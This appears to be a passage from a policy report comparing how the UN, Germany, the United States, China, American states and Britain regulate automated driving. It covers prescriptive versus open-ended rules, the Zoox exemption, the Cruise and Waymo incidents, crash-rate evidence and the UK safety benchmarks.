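The regulation has a numerical test for the most common danger in dense traffic, a slower car cutting in ahead. Provided the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever

TTC > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35.

Here v is the speed at which the automated car is closing on the other, in metres per second. TTC is the time to collision in seconds (the gap divided by v), measured when the other car's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The 6 is the deceleration from firm braking, in metres per second squared, and the 0.35 is the delay in seconds before the brakes take hold.

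Suppose the automated car is closing on the other car at 10 metres per second. It gains 3.5 metres during the delay and another 8.3 metres while braking to match the other car's speed. If the gap is more than about 11.8 metres, the system must prevent the crash. If the gap is smaller, the regulation allows that a crash may be unavoidable.

An engineer can design to that, and an approval authority can check it on a test track. The KBA approved the first system, from Mercedes-Benz, in December 2021, eleven months after the regulation took effect. That compares well with the German Level 4 route, which had produced no passenger service after four years. However, keeping to a lane in a traffic jam is far easier than driving across a city.

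Such a test covers only one situation, and city driving contains far too many for anyone to write a formula for each. Regulation 157 itself supplements its numerical requirements with a general duty not to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

The regulations on automated driving systems that the UN's vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026 rely much more on such open-ended duties. One of the two parallel texts is for countries that use type approval, and the other also suits countries with self-certification, such as the United States. At a March meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the regulations depend more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria.

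The manufacturer must submit to an audit of how it manages safety over the life of the system, and show that its simulations are credible. It must also demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk, record safety data in every vehicle and report on performance once the cars are on the road. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. A later section discusses the difficulties this benchmark raises.

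This gives up some certainty to gain coverage. A maker can no longer work out from the text alone whether its car will pass, as it could with the cut-in formula, and two national authorities could disagree about the same safety case. The negotiators saw the problem and were already writing a separate document on guidance and interpretation. If authorities follow it closely, it will supply much of the detail missing from the regulations, in a form that should be easier to revise.

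A safety case also leaves in place older rules that assume a driver. Alongside the new texts, the forum amended about 90 existing regulations so that they would still make sense for a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. Canada's representative said the work went back ten years.

### The American vehicle standards

American carmakers certify their own vehicles under the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes and enforces. Congress required in 1966 that each standard "be stated in objective terms". In a 1972 dispute over crash-test dummies, a federal appeals court explained that a test must give the same result when repeated under the same conditions, and that compliance must depend on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion. Objective standards suit self-certification because a company can't certify its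 own product against a requirement whose meaning depends on an official's opinion.

The act's objectivity requirement also makes a safety case hard to use as a federal standard, because someone has to judge whether its argument is good enough. NHTSA is trying to write driving standards that meet what it calls the act's "strict objectivity requirements". NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million research consortium in July 2026 to gather the data. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters he expected the first such standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029.

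Until then, no federal standard sets how well an automated car must drive. A company could therefore fit an ADS to an ordinary car, keep the steering wheel and pedals, and need no federal approval, so only state law could keep the car off public roads. A company that designed a car from scratch for passengers alone faced one federal rule after another. The federal standards delayed cars with no place for a driver but did little to delay driverless driving itself.

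This happens even in performance standards, such as the one for brakes. That standard requires hand or foot controls, and it separately defines its stopping test, 70 metres from 100 kilometres per hour, partly by how hard the driver presses the pedal. A car without a pedal can stop within that distance but can't be tested this way. NHTSA acknowledged in the Federal Register (2026) that many of its standards specified test inputs and hardware to suit the technology of the 1970s or 1980s, and that it had never updated some of them.

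#### The Zoox exemption

A manufacturer can ask NHTSA for an exemption to put up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year on the road. For a driverless car, it usually has to show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as a compliant one and that the exemption is in the public interest. In 2020, NHTSA exempted Nuro's small delivery vehicle, which carries no people. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, applied for an exemption for its Origin shuttle but, InsideEVs reports, never received one. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy conceded in NHTSA's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Streamlines Exemption Process* that critics had "rightly" attacked the process for taking years.

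Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, first certified its robotaxi as compliant instead of seeking an exemption, although the vehicle has two rows of seats facing each other and no manual controls. In a letter to NHTSA, Zoox defended this as a reasonable reading of the standards, while recognising that the agency thought they required hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors. Even rules this detailed left room for argument when applied to a vehicle their drafters had not imagined.

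Zoox then applied for an exemption. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments by 10 April and granted the application on 30 July, the first exemption for a passenger vehicle with no manual controls. It runs for two years and covers parts of eight standards:

| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| 103 | Windscreen defrosting and defogging |
| 104 | Windscreen wiping and washing |
| 108 | Lamps and reflectors |
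| 111 | Rear visibility |
| 135 | Brakes |
| 201 | Protection of occupants from the car's interior |
| 205 | Window glass |
| 208 | Protection of occupants in a crash |

The last entry sounds alarming, but NHTSA's plans for updating standards 201 and 208 concern sun visors and warning labels.

The terms of the exemption are more novel than the waiver itself. NHTSA used to fix any conditions for the life of the vehicle. *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (NHTSA, 2026) explains why this failed for automated cars. A fleet may begin at low speed in one neighbourhood and operate quite differently two years later, so officials had to foresee every stage before they could approve the first. The exemption now contains one permanent condition, that the company obey a separate document called an operational authorization. NHTSA can rewrite that document as the software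 improves or as problems appear, and the company can start work under the first version at once.

Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's summary, lists the main terms of Zoox's authorization. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times. The cars may not run in bad weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight. Zoox must send NHTSA monthly reports of events such as lane departures and traffic citations, and must be able to stop the whole fleet if the agency orders it. NHTSA may change, suspend or withdraw the authorization at its discretion.

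These are mostly prescriptive rules, and a company can easily tell whether a seven-year-old is travelling alone. The time it takes to revise them has changed. The operational authorization goes a step further than Kaplow's idea of delegating revision to an agency, since NHTSA can change the terms without a new rulemaking. But the terms bind only one company and depend on officials' discretion, so a rival can't tell from reading them what it would have to do.

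The exemption does not let Zoox sell the vehicles, and the company still needs state and local approval before it can charge fares. The cap of 2,500 vehicles a year hardly constrains Zoox yet, since Carrier Management (2026) puts the fleet at 105. The same report describes a recall of the whole fleet that month because the software might fail to detect heavy smoke. Morrison had just written to the whole industry about driverless cars obstructing police and firefighters. None of the eight standards concerns smoke or fire engines. NHTSA dealt with the software's smoke problem through the least prescriptive part of the federal act, its power over safety defects, which rests on an open-ended test of unreasonable risk.

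#### Rewriting the standards one at a time

Exemptions are meant to be a stopgap while NHTSA amends the standards. In 2017 the agency began a research project that examined 81 standards for conflicts with automated vehicles. A final rule in 2022 adapted the requirements for protecting occupants in a crash. By autumn 2026 NHTSA had proposed changes to six more standards, on gear displays, defrosting, wipers, tyre placards, brakes and lamps.

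The change to the brake pedal requirement was still only a proposal. NHTSA published it on 26 June 2026, nine years after the research began, and later gave the public an extra 30 days to comment. The proposal would drop the pedal requirement and let cars with no manual controls take the stopping test in a different way. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the existing requirement binds manufacturers until a final rule takes effect.

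The lighting proposal, announced on 23 October, would also require cyan lamps that identify an automated car. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, suspects that the package particularly suits Tesla. Tesla does stand to gain, because it has begun building the Cybercab, a car without manual controls, but so does Zoox. Such suspicion is hard to avoid when detailed rules have to fit a product that only a few companies make.

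NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once the changes are complete. Of the eight standards in the Zoox exemption, the agency has proposed changes to four and plans to amend three others. It has neither proposed nor planned changes to the remaining standard, which covers window glass, so a car like Zoox's might still need an exemption for its windows.

### Counting the changes

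| Body of law | Changes made, 2016 to 2026 | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention | 2 amendments | None |
| German road traffic law | 2 acts and 1 ordinance | Tests for operating areas |
| UN vehicle regulations | Regulation 157 and its extension to 130 km/h, 2 ADS regulations, about 90 amendments | Guidance on interpretation |
| US federal vehicle standards | 1 final rule, 1 interim rule on exemptions, exemptions for Nuro and Zoox | Proposals for 6 standards, plans for 5 more, all driving standards |

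The number of rule changes is a poor measure of how hard they are to make. The UN system needed by far the most and the United States rather few, but the UN forum voted on its 90 amendments as a package, whereas each American proposal needs its own rulemaking and can be challenged in its own lawsuit. National Law Review suggests that handling the standards separately may speed up the work, since NHTSA can start with those that are easiest to revise. So far it has also meant that no car without manual controls can be sold in the ordinary way.

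All four bodies of law are largely prescriptive, but their records differ greatly. Germany wrote a complete framework in under three years, while the American agency took nine to propose removing a pedal requirement. The prescriptive form of the rules can't explain that difference, but the procedure for changing them might.

### China and the claim that prescriptive law is slow

China is the strongest counterexample to the claim that prescriptive law is slow. It regulates vehicles in detail, and its national road traffic law was written for human drivers. Yet in August 2022, a month after Germany's ordinance took effect, the technology company Baidu began charging passengers in Wuhan and Chongqing for rides with nobody in the driver's seat, under permits from the two cities. By September 2026, Kizilirmak reports, more than 8,000 robotaxis were in commercial service in over 20 cities, mainly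 in the United States and China.

A local permit lets a city admit a named company to a few districts and expand the area after seeing the results, without waiting for a national law. It works much like NHTSA's operational authorization and has the same drawback: the company can operate only at the discretion of officials. Operation under such a permit isn't routine use on the strict definition used here. Even so, Chinese passengers were riding in driverless taxis while Germany, where routine use was lawful, had only trials.

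China's national rules became stricter, however, for cars that only assist a human driver. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three people. Its driver-assistance system had been steering at about 116 kilometres per hour and warned the driver only seconds before the impact. Within three weeks the industry ministry had told carmakers to stop advertising such systems as autonomous driving and to test software updates properly before sending them to customers. A mandatory national standard for driver assistance followed in July 2026.

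Chinese authorities tightened the requirements for driver-assistance systems, which depend on a person who may have stopped paying attention, while cities went on admitting robotaxis, which don't rely on a driver.

A month later, on 4 August, the ministry announced a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. According to People's Daily's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026), manufacturers must manage safety throughout the life of the product and test in simulation, on closed tracks and on the road, and Level 3 cars must also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. The standard replaces one from 2024 that was only a recommendation, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). The announcement came six weeks after the UN vote. China's delegate had told the UN negotiators in January that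 the national text was based on their draft, with more detailed provisions added.

A prescriptive system can revise its rules within two years when one ministry controls the text and can build on work done elsewhere. China's approach has been fast, but its safety is harder to judge. American companies must report crashes involving automated cars to NHTSA, while there is little comparable public data on Chinese robotaxis. The new standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, almost five years after the first paid driverless rides in Wuhan.

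## How have driverless cars fared in the American states that admitted them early?

Federal law left each American state to decide whether to allow driverless cars with ordinary controls on the road. Arizona and Texas relied mainly on existing traffic law, and on negligence claims if a car hurt someone. California required companies to obtain a series of permits. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in all three states. Waymo, the largest operator, runs much the same software in each, so the states can be compared with the car held roughly constant.

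### Light authorisation and staged permits

In 2015, Arizona's governor invited companies to test automated cars. A March 2018 executive order covered cars with nobody inside to take over. A company had to state in writing that its car met federal standards or had an exemption, could obey traffic law, and would bring itself safely to a stop if the system failed. The state didn't test those statements. The legislature put similar terms into a statute in 2021.

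Texas's 2017 act required driverless cars to be insured, carry a recording device and be capable of obeying traffic law, and it barred cities from adding their own rules. Since 2026 companies have also needed a state authorisation, which officials can suspend, so Texas is now closer to California's approach.

California passed its law earlier than either, in 2012, but its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did not accept applications for cars without a safety driver until April 2018. A company needs one DMV permit to test with a safety driver, a second to test without one and a third to deploy. It also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge fares.

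| State | Driverless operation expressly lawful | First driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | March 2018 | October 2020, Waymo, near Phoenix |
| California | April 2018, with permits | February 2022, Cruise, San Francisco (paid from June) |
| Texas | September 2017 | December 2022, Cruise, Austin |

Arizona and Texas could hardly have done better on the first measure of speed used here, since both had made driverless service lawful before anyone was ready to offer it. California's permits cost time. The Utilities Commission alone took about seven months over Cruise's application to charge fares. Even so, San Franciscans could ride in a driverless taxi before Texans could, although Texas law had been ready for five years. (Whether location and investment explain where the companies went is a question for a later section.)

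The law made a clearer difference to lorries. California banned automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds until April 2026. In Texas, Aurora ran its first driverless lorries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but put an observer back in the cab within weeks at the manufacturer's request.

Driverless taxi service has grown quickly. Waymo's fully driverless cars covered 65,000 miles between January 2019 and September 2020, according to *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users*. By autumn 2025, the company's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo now serves 15 American cities. Waymo's federal filings count the fleet nationally, so they don't show how many cars each state has.

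### California's rules of April 2026

California replaced its regulations on 28 April 2026. A company must now complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can deploy a light vehicle, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Heavy vehicles require 500,000 miles in each phase. The law firm Covington adds that 200,000 of those million miles must be driven in California.

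These are prescriptive rules, and the one for cars is easy to meet. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day finish a 50,000-mile phase in 50 days. Waymo's fleet, which drives two million miles a week, covers that distance in about four hours.

A 50,000-mile test can only catch a very bad system. Waymo's researchers have estimated that human drivers in its early cities had about 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.14 per 50,000 miles. A car five times as dangerous would average 0.7, so it would have an even chance of finishing the test without an injury crash.

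The DMV must therefore rely mainly on the safety case to judge whether a system is safe. The company must submit evidence on at least 14 subjects set by the DMV, which assesses the evidence and may bring in outside experts. Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must find that the company has tested enough to show that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". Covington points out that the regulations don't define that phrase. Germany's experience with operating areas suggests that the lack of a definition could cause delay.

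The regulations also slow later changes. Seven kinds of change, including a change to the days the cars run, require a modified permit, for which a company must log more miles and submit more documents. The DMV can now restrict a company without suspending it, by limiting its fleet size, locations or speed, or by keeping its cars off the road in certain weather.

### Why driverless cars were hard to ticket

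In California, an officer who stops a speeding motorist writes a ticket to the driver, who signs a promise to appear in court. A driverless car has nobody to sign, though this was not a problem for parking tickets, which go to the registered owner. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in front of them and could only contact the company.

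California's speed limits and turning rules were still precise, but the state had no one to hold responsible when a driverless car broke them. Texas had solved this in 2017 with one sentence, which treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator under traffic law, whether or not anyone is in the car. One sentence in Arizona's 2018 order likewise let police ticket the company.

California chose a different remedy, which took effect on 1 July 2026. An officer who sees a violation can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, and may leave it in the car with the registration papers. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. A company that doesn't may lose its permit, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). California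 enforces the notice through the permit instead of a fine, and the permit probably matters more to a large company than a few hundred dollars. One weakness is that the DMV depends on the company to forward evidence against itself.

### Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety driver was streaming a television programme on her phone. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was in control.

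Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days later. Uber had already stopped its tests, so the order mainly kept it from restarting them. The investigators criticised the state for having no process for reviewing a company's safety plan before the company tested on public roads.

No court ruled on how much care a company like Uber owes under negligence law, including whether a careful company would have disabled the brakes or left one person to watch the road for hours. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. A prosecutor decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, more than five years after the crash.

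A crash involving a Cruise robotaxi tested California's permit system for driverless cars. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV accused Cruise of first showing officials a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this accusation. The DMV received the full footage on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits 11 days later, on 24 October.

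The suspension applied only in California. Cruise could lawfully have kept operating in Arizona and Texas, but it stopped everywhere two days later. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise settled with the injured woman and later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

The permit let the DMV stop the cars without first proving negligence, but the Arizona governor, who had far less legal authority, stopped them in less than half the time. He knew the main facts from the first day, whereas the DMV had to discover them. Speed in these two cases seems to have depended more on what officials knew than on their powers.

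### Waymo on the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. On two days in April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

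Waymo restricted its own freeway driving after each set of incidents. It decided on a recall on 8 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June. A recall in this field usually means a software update, and because Waymo owns the cars, no customer has to bring one to a garage.

The fix didn't keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts 11 further incidents between 1 October and 9 November. In one, on 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another Waymo tried to get past police who were deliberately slowing the traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The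 bar lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

Nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident. Within a week, the DMV responded but let Waymo keep driving on city streets, a much narrower response than the Cruise suspension. Waymo then chose to withdraw from freeways in Phoenix, Austin and Miami too, where California has no authority. As with Cruise, one state's permit system led a company to stop cars across the country.

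Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. The first concerns closed freeway lanes and has no permanent remedy yet. The second followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Reports of the recalls' size differ, partly because the figure for June also circulated in November. The numbers in the federal filings are:

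| Recall | Vehicles | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals |

### How Waymo's crash rate compares

Despite these failures, the crash record looks very good. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel to human crash rates, which they drew from police reports and state mileage data for the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, 92 percent fewer involving pedestrians and 82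 percent fewer involving cyclists.

An insurance comparison by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human-driven cars. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent against recent cars with modern driver assistance, so newer vehicles don't explain much of the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes that comparison and puts Waymo's total mileage at 170.7 million by the end of 2025 and 200 million by February 2026.

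The best independent check comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), they found that Waymo's driverless cars had a police-reportable crash rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. This reduction is smaller than Waymo's headline figures, but it covers minor crashes as well as those with injuries.

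Jang also describes problems with the federal crash reports on which most of this work depends. The operators write the accounts themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but a language model reading the written accounts reached that conclusion in only 7. Researchers who rely on these accounts may therefore assign too little blame to the automated car.

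Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes that Jang compared, against 66 percent of the crashes of human-driven cars. But about half of the driverless cars in Jang's data were empty when they crashed, so they had no passengers to injure. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44 percent, so about 42 percent of the difference comes from empty cars rather than better driving.

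Some of the errors make driverless cars look less safe than they are. Operators tow even lightly damaged cars when they can't resume driving themselves, so counting crashes that ended with a tow exaggerates how serious their crashes are. Waymo's researchers also found in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that human crash rates peak at weekends and between midnight and 4 a.m., so an all-day average is an unfair benchmark for a taxi fleet that is busy at those hours.

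Human drivers don't report every crash, so researchers raise the human crash rate to account for the unreported ones. The size of Waymo's advantage therefore depends partly on their estimate of how many crashes go unreported. The advantage is too large for this correction to eliminate it, but the difference between 82 and 92 percent is not very reliable.

The larger gap in the evidence is freeway driving. The 56.7 million miles predate Waymo's public freeway service, so the peer-reviewed results don't cover the setting in which the DMV found an imminent hazard. They don't cover other companies either, because few operators publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate. California's new rules require companies to report that mileage.

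Crash rates can't establish which state's law is safer. Pulse 2.0's *Waymo* summarises the company's own figures, which put serious-injury crashes well below the human benchmark in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. A company that builds its software to satisfy California will probably run the same software in Arizona, which then gets some of the benefit of California's scrutiny without having to do the scrutiny itself.

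### Why deaths are hard to judge

In 2023 the United States had about 1.26 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. If a machine caused deaths at that rate, r, the probability of its driving m miles without one would be

e^(−r × m).

At the human rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, driverless cars would have to travel about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is lower. Human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over that distance, and the probability of their having none is about 5 percent. A single death in a driverless car's record would raise the required mileage considerably.

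| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 240 million |
| 1 | 380 million |
| 2 | 500 million |

Driverless cars with half the death rate of human drivers would have only a 22 percent chance of covering 240 million miles without a death, so even good ones could easily fail this test.

Waymo must have passed 240 million miles during 2026, given how fast its mileage was growing, but this doesn't settle the matter because its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. It seems absurd to count that death against the software, but an analyst who excludes blameless crashes for the machine must also exclude them for human drivers, since the national rate of 1.26 includes deaths regardless of fault. Excluding them lowers the human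 rate and raises the required mileage.

Waymo drives mostly on urban roads, which are less deadly than average. If the death rate for human drivers on those roads is half the national rate, Waymo's cars would have to drive 480 million miles to support a comparison with human drivers.

The calculation also assumes that the driving system stays the same while the miles are collected. Waymo was driving more than 3.5 million miles a week in early 2026. At that pace, collecting 240 million miles takes over a year, and the company updates its software many times a year, so most of the evidence strictly concerns versions that are no longer in use.

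### The school buses

One such change caused the school-bus violations. The law on stopping for school buses is about as precise as a traffic rule can be. American states require drivers to stop for a school bus showing flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and to stay stopped until the signals end.

Waymo's software also had a feature meant to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. From then on, the feature could make a car that had stopped for a school bus calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on past the stop arm. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September and lists 12 related citations by mid-November, with no collisions.

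In effect, the software weighed a fixed rule against another consideration, much as a court does when it applies a standard. The engineers corrected this by stopping the car from putting the other consideration ahead of the rule.

The fault was easy to prove because the rule was precise. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, Michigan Public (2025) reports, a car drove past while a student was still in the road. If the law had only required drivers to pass school buses with reasonable care, Waymo could have argued that its sensors were working and that it hadn't hit anyone. Each case might then have depended on how close the child was.

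Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that, before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and that the company said its update made its cars better than humans in this situation. Surveys of American bus drivers suggest that human drivers make tens of millions of illegal passes a year.

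That comparison is relevant to whether the cars should be on the road at all, but it is no defence to a particular violation. A motorist can't escape a school-bus ticket by pointing to 20 years without a crash. A practical reason to treat the cars' violations differently from an average is that a single software release put the same fault into 3,067 cars, which would all have repeated it at the same bus stops every school day, whereas human drivers make this mistake individually.

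Central control should also have made the fault quick to correct. Waymo updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November, less than two months after the first known case. But Austin officials reported at least three more violations after the update was complete, according to The Washington Times (2025). On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo answers that it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

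In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, which would have suspended service for a few hours a day. The district could not require this, because Texas had taken away local power over automated vehicles and the state did not yet issue a permit that it could restrict.

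## How careful must a machine be, and compared with whom?

When Waymo updated the cars that had driven past stopped school buses, it said that they now did better than human drivers. Whether that is reassuring depends on which drivers it means, since human drivers include drunk drivers as well as people who almost never crash. Britain has put a comparison with human drivers into a statute and is still working out what it means.

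### The self-driving test

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the transport secretary to authorise a car that satisfies the "self-driving test". The car must be designed to drive itself without anyone watching the road in order to step in. It must also be able to do this "safely and legally", which the Act defines as driving to an "acceptably safe standard" with an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. Whether a car passes can depend on where and in what circumstances it drives, so it might pass for motorways but not for central London.

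"Acceptably safe" is a very open standard, so the Act requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles to guide the decision. These principles must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without the cars. The wording is close to that of the criminal law on careless driving, where the test is whether a motorist fell below the standard of a competent and careful driver. Courts have applied this test case by case for decades without needing a general definition.

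Precise traffic rules still matter under this open test. A single infraction gives the transport secretary grounds to suspend or withdraw an authorisation, even if the car's overall risk of infractions is acceptably low. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales, whose four-year review led to the Act, had recommended in their 2022 joint report that regulators should investigate an incident and could penalise it, but should withdraw authorisation from cars that met the safety standard overall only if similar incidents were likely to push them below it. A fault that one software release copies into a whole fleet could well have that effect.

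### A permit that nobody had used

The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but the transport secretary can't authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles. The government called for evidence in summer 2025 and published a draft of them on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Lightwood told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that it would receive the statement in 2027. The government expects the full framework to be in place in the second half of that year.

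In the meantime, a company can apply for a permit to run a pilot passenger service with no driver, under a part of the Act that came into force on 15 May 2026. By early September, no company had completed the first stage of that process in London, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September, but under ordinary private hire licences. These require a licensed driver in the driver's seat, who remains legally responsible for the whole journey.

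The national government issues the pilot permits, but for a service in London it needs the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) notes that TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide but given no date. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, also blames technical trouble, infighting at TfL and a power struggle in City Hall, so the law only partly explains the delay.

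Britain is well behind Germany on the first measure of speed used here, although its Act is much less prescriptive than the German rules. Officials can't approve anything until someone has settled what an open requirement means, as with Germany's operating areas. In Britain, that is due to take about three years from the passage of the Act.

### Three benchmarks and one crash

The Law Commissions asked for views on three possible benchmarks, which they ranked from the most to the least demanding:

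- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer overall than the average human driver

A hypothetical crash shows how they differ. An automated car is travelling at the speed limit of 30 miles per hour when a van that has been edging out of a side road suddenly pulls across 15 metres ahead. The car starts braking after 0.35 seconds, as hard as in the UN's cut-in test, and hits the van at about 17 miles per hour.

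A human driver might take 1.6 seconds to react. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's summary of responses with the same title as the draft, includes evidence that courts consider this time reasonable. If nothing about the van had seemed suspicious, this driver would hit it at 30 before touching the brake. A careful driver would have seen the van creeping forward, slowed to 20 and moved a foot to the brake. With a reaction time of 0.7 seconds, the careful driver would stop about two metres short of the van.

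Suppose the average driver is the one who takes 1.6 seconds. The table gives the verdicts on the automated car, and on the same car if it had misread a sign and was driving at 30 where the limit was 20.

| Benchmark | The limit is 30 | The limit is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Competent and careful driver | Fails | Fails |
| Driver who causes no fault accident | Passes, because the van driver is to blame | Fails, because the car shares the blame |
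| Better than the average driver | Passes | Passes, if most people there also drive at 30 |

In practice, a court might assign the automated car some of the blame even if it was travelling at the lawful speed, because it failed to anticipate the van. The average-driver benchmark measures the rate of harm over many journeys, so a single crash cannot show whether a car meets it.

None of the benchmarks won a majority among the 89 responses to the Law Commissions. Twenty-four respondents supported requiring machines to be better than the average driver, 22 chose the standard of a competent and careful driver, and 5 chose that of a driver who does not cause a fault accident. The other 38 proposed variations or something else. The Institute of Highway Engineers wanted at least 75 percent fewer casualties per kilometre on the same types of road, while Cycling UK wanted cars never to drive in a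 way that would lose a learner points in a driving test.

A drawback of using the average driver as the benchmark is that the average includes people who should not be driving. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a city's drivers have 100 injury crashes a year, and that drunk, drugged and disqualified drivers cause 30 of them while covering hardly any of the mileage. An automated fleet that would have 80 crashes over the same distance is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the sober, licensed drivers, who have 70.

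The Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales objected to a low benchmark on more than statistical grounds. Courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people between 2009 and 2018 for causing death or serious injury by driving. Under a low benchmark, a regulator would have to accept an occasional crash as bad as a drunk driver's as part of running the system, and there would be no driver to punish.

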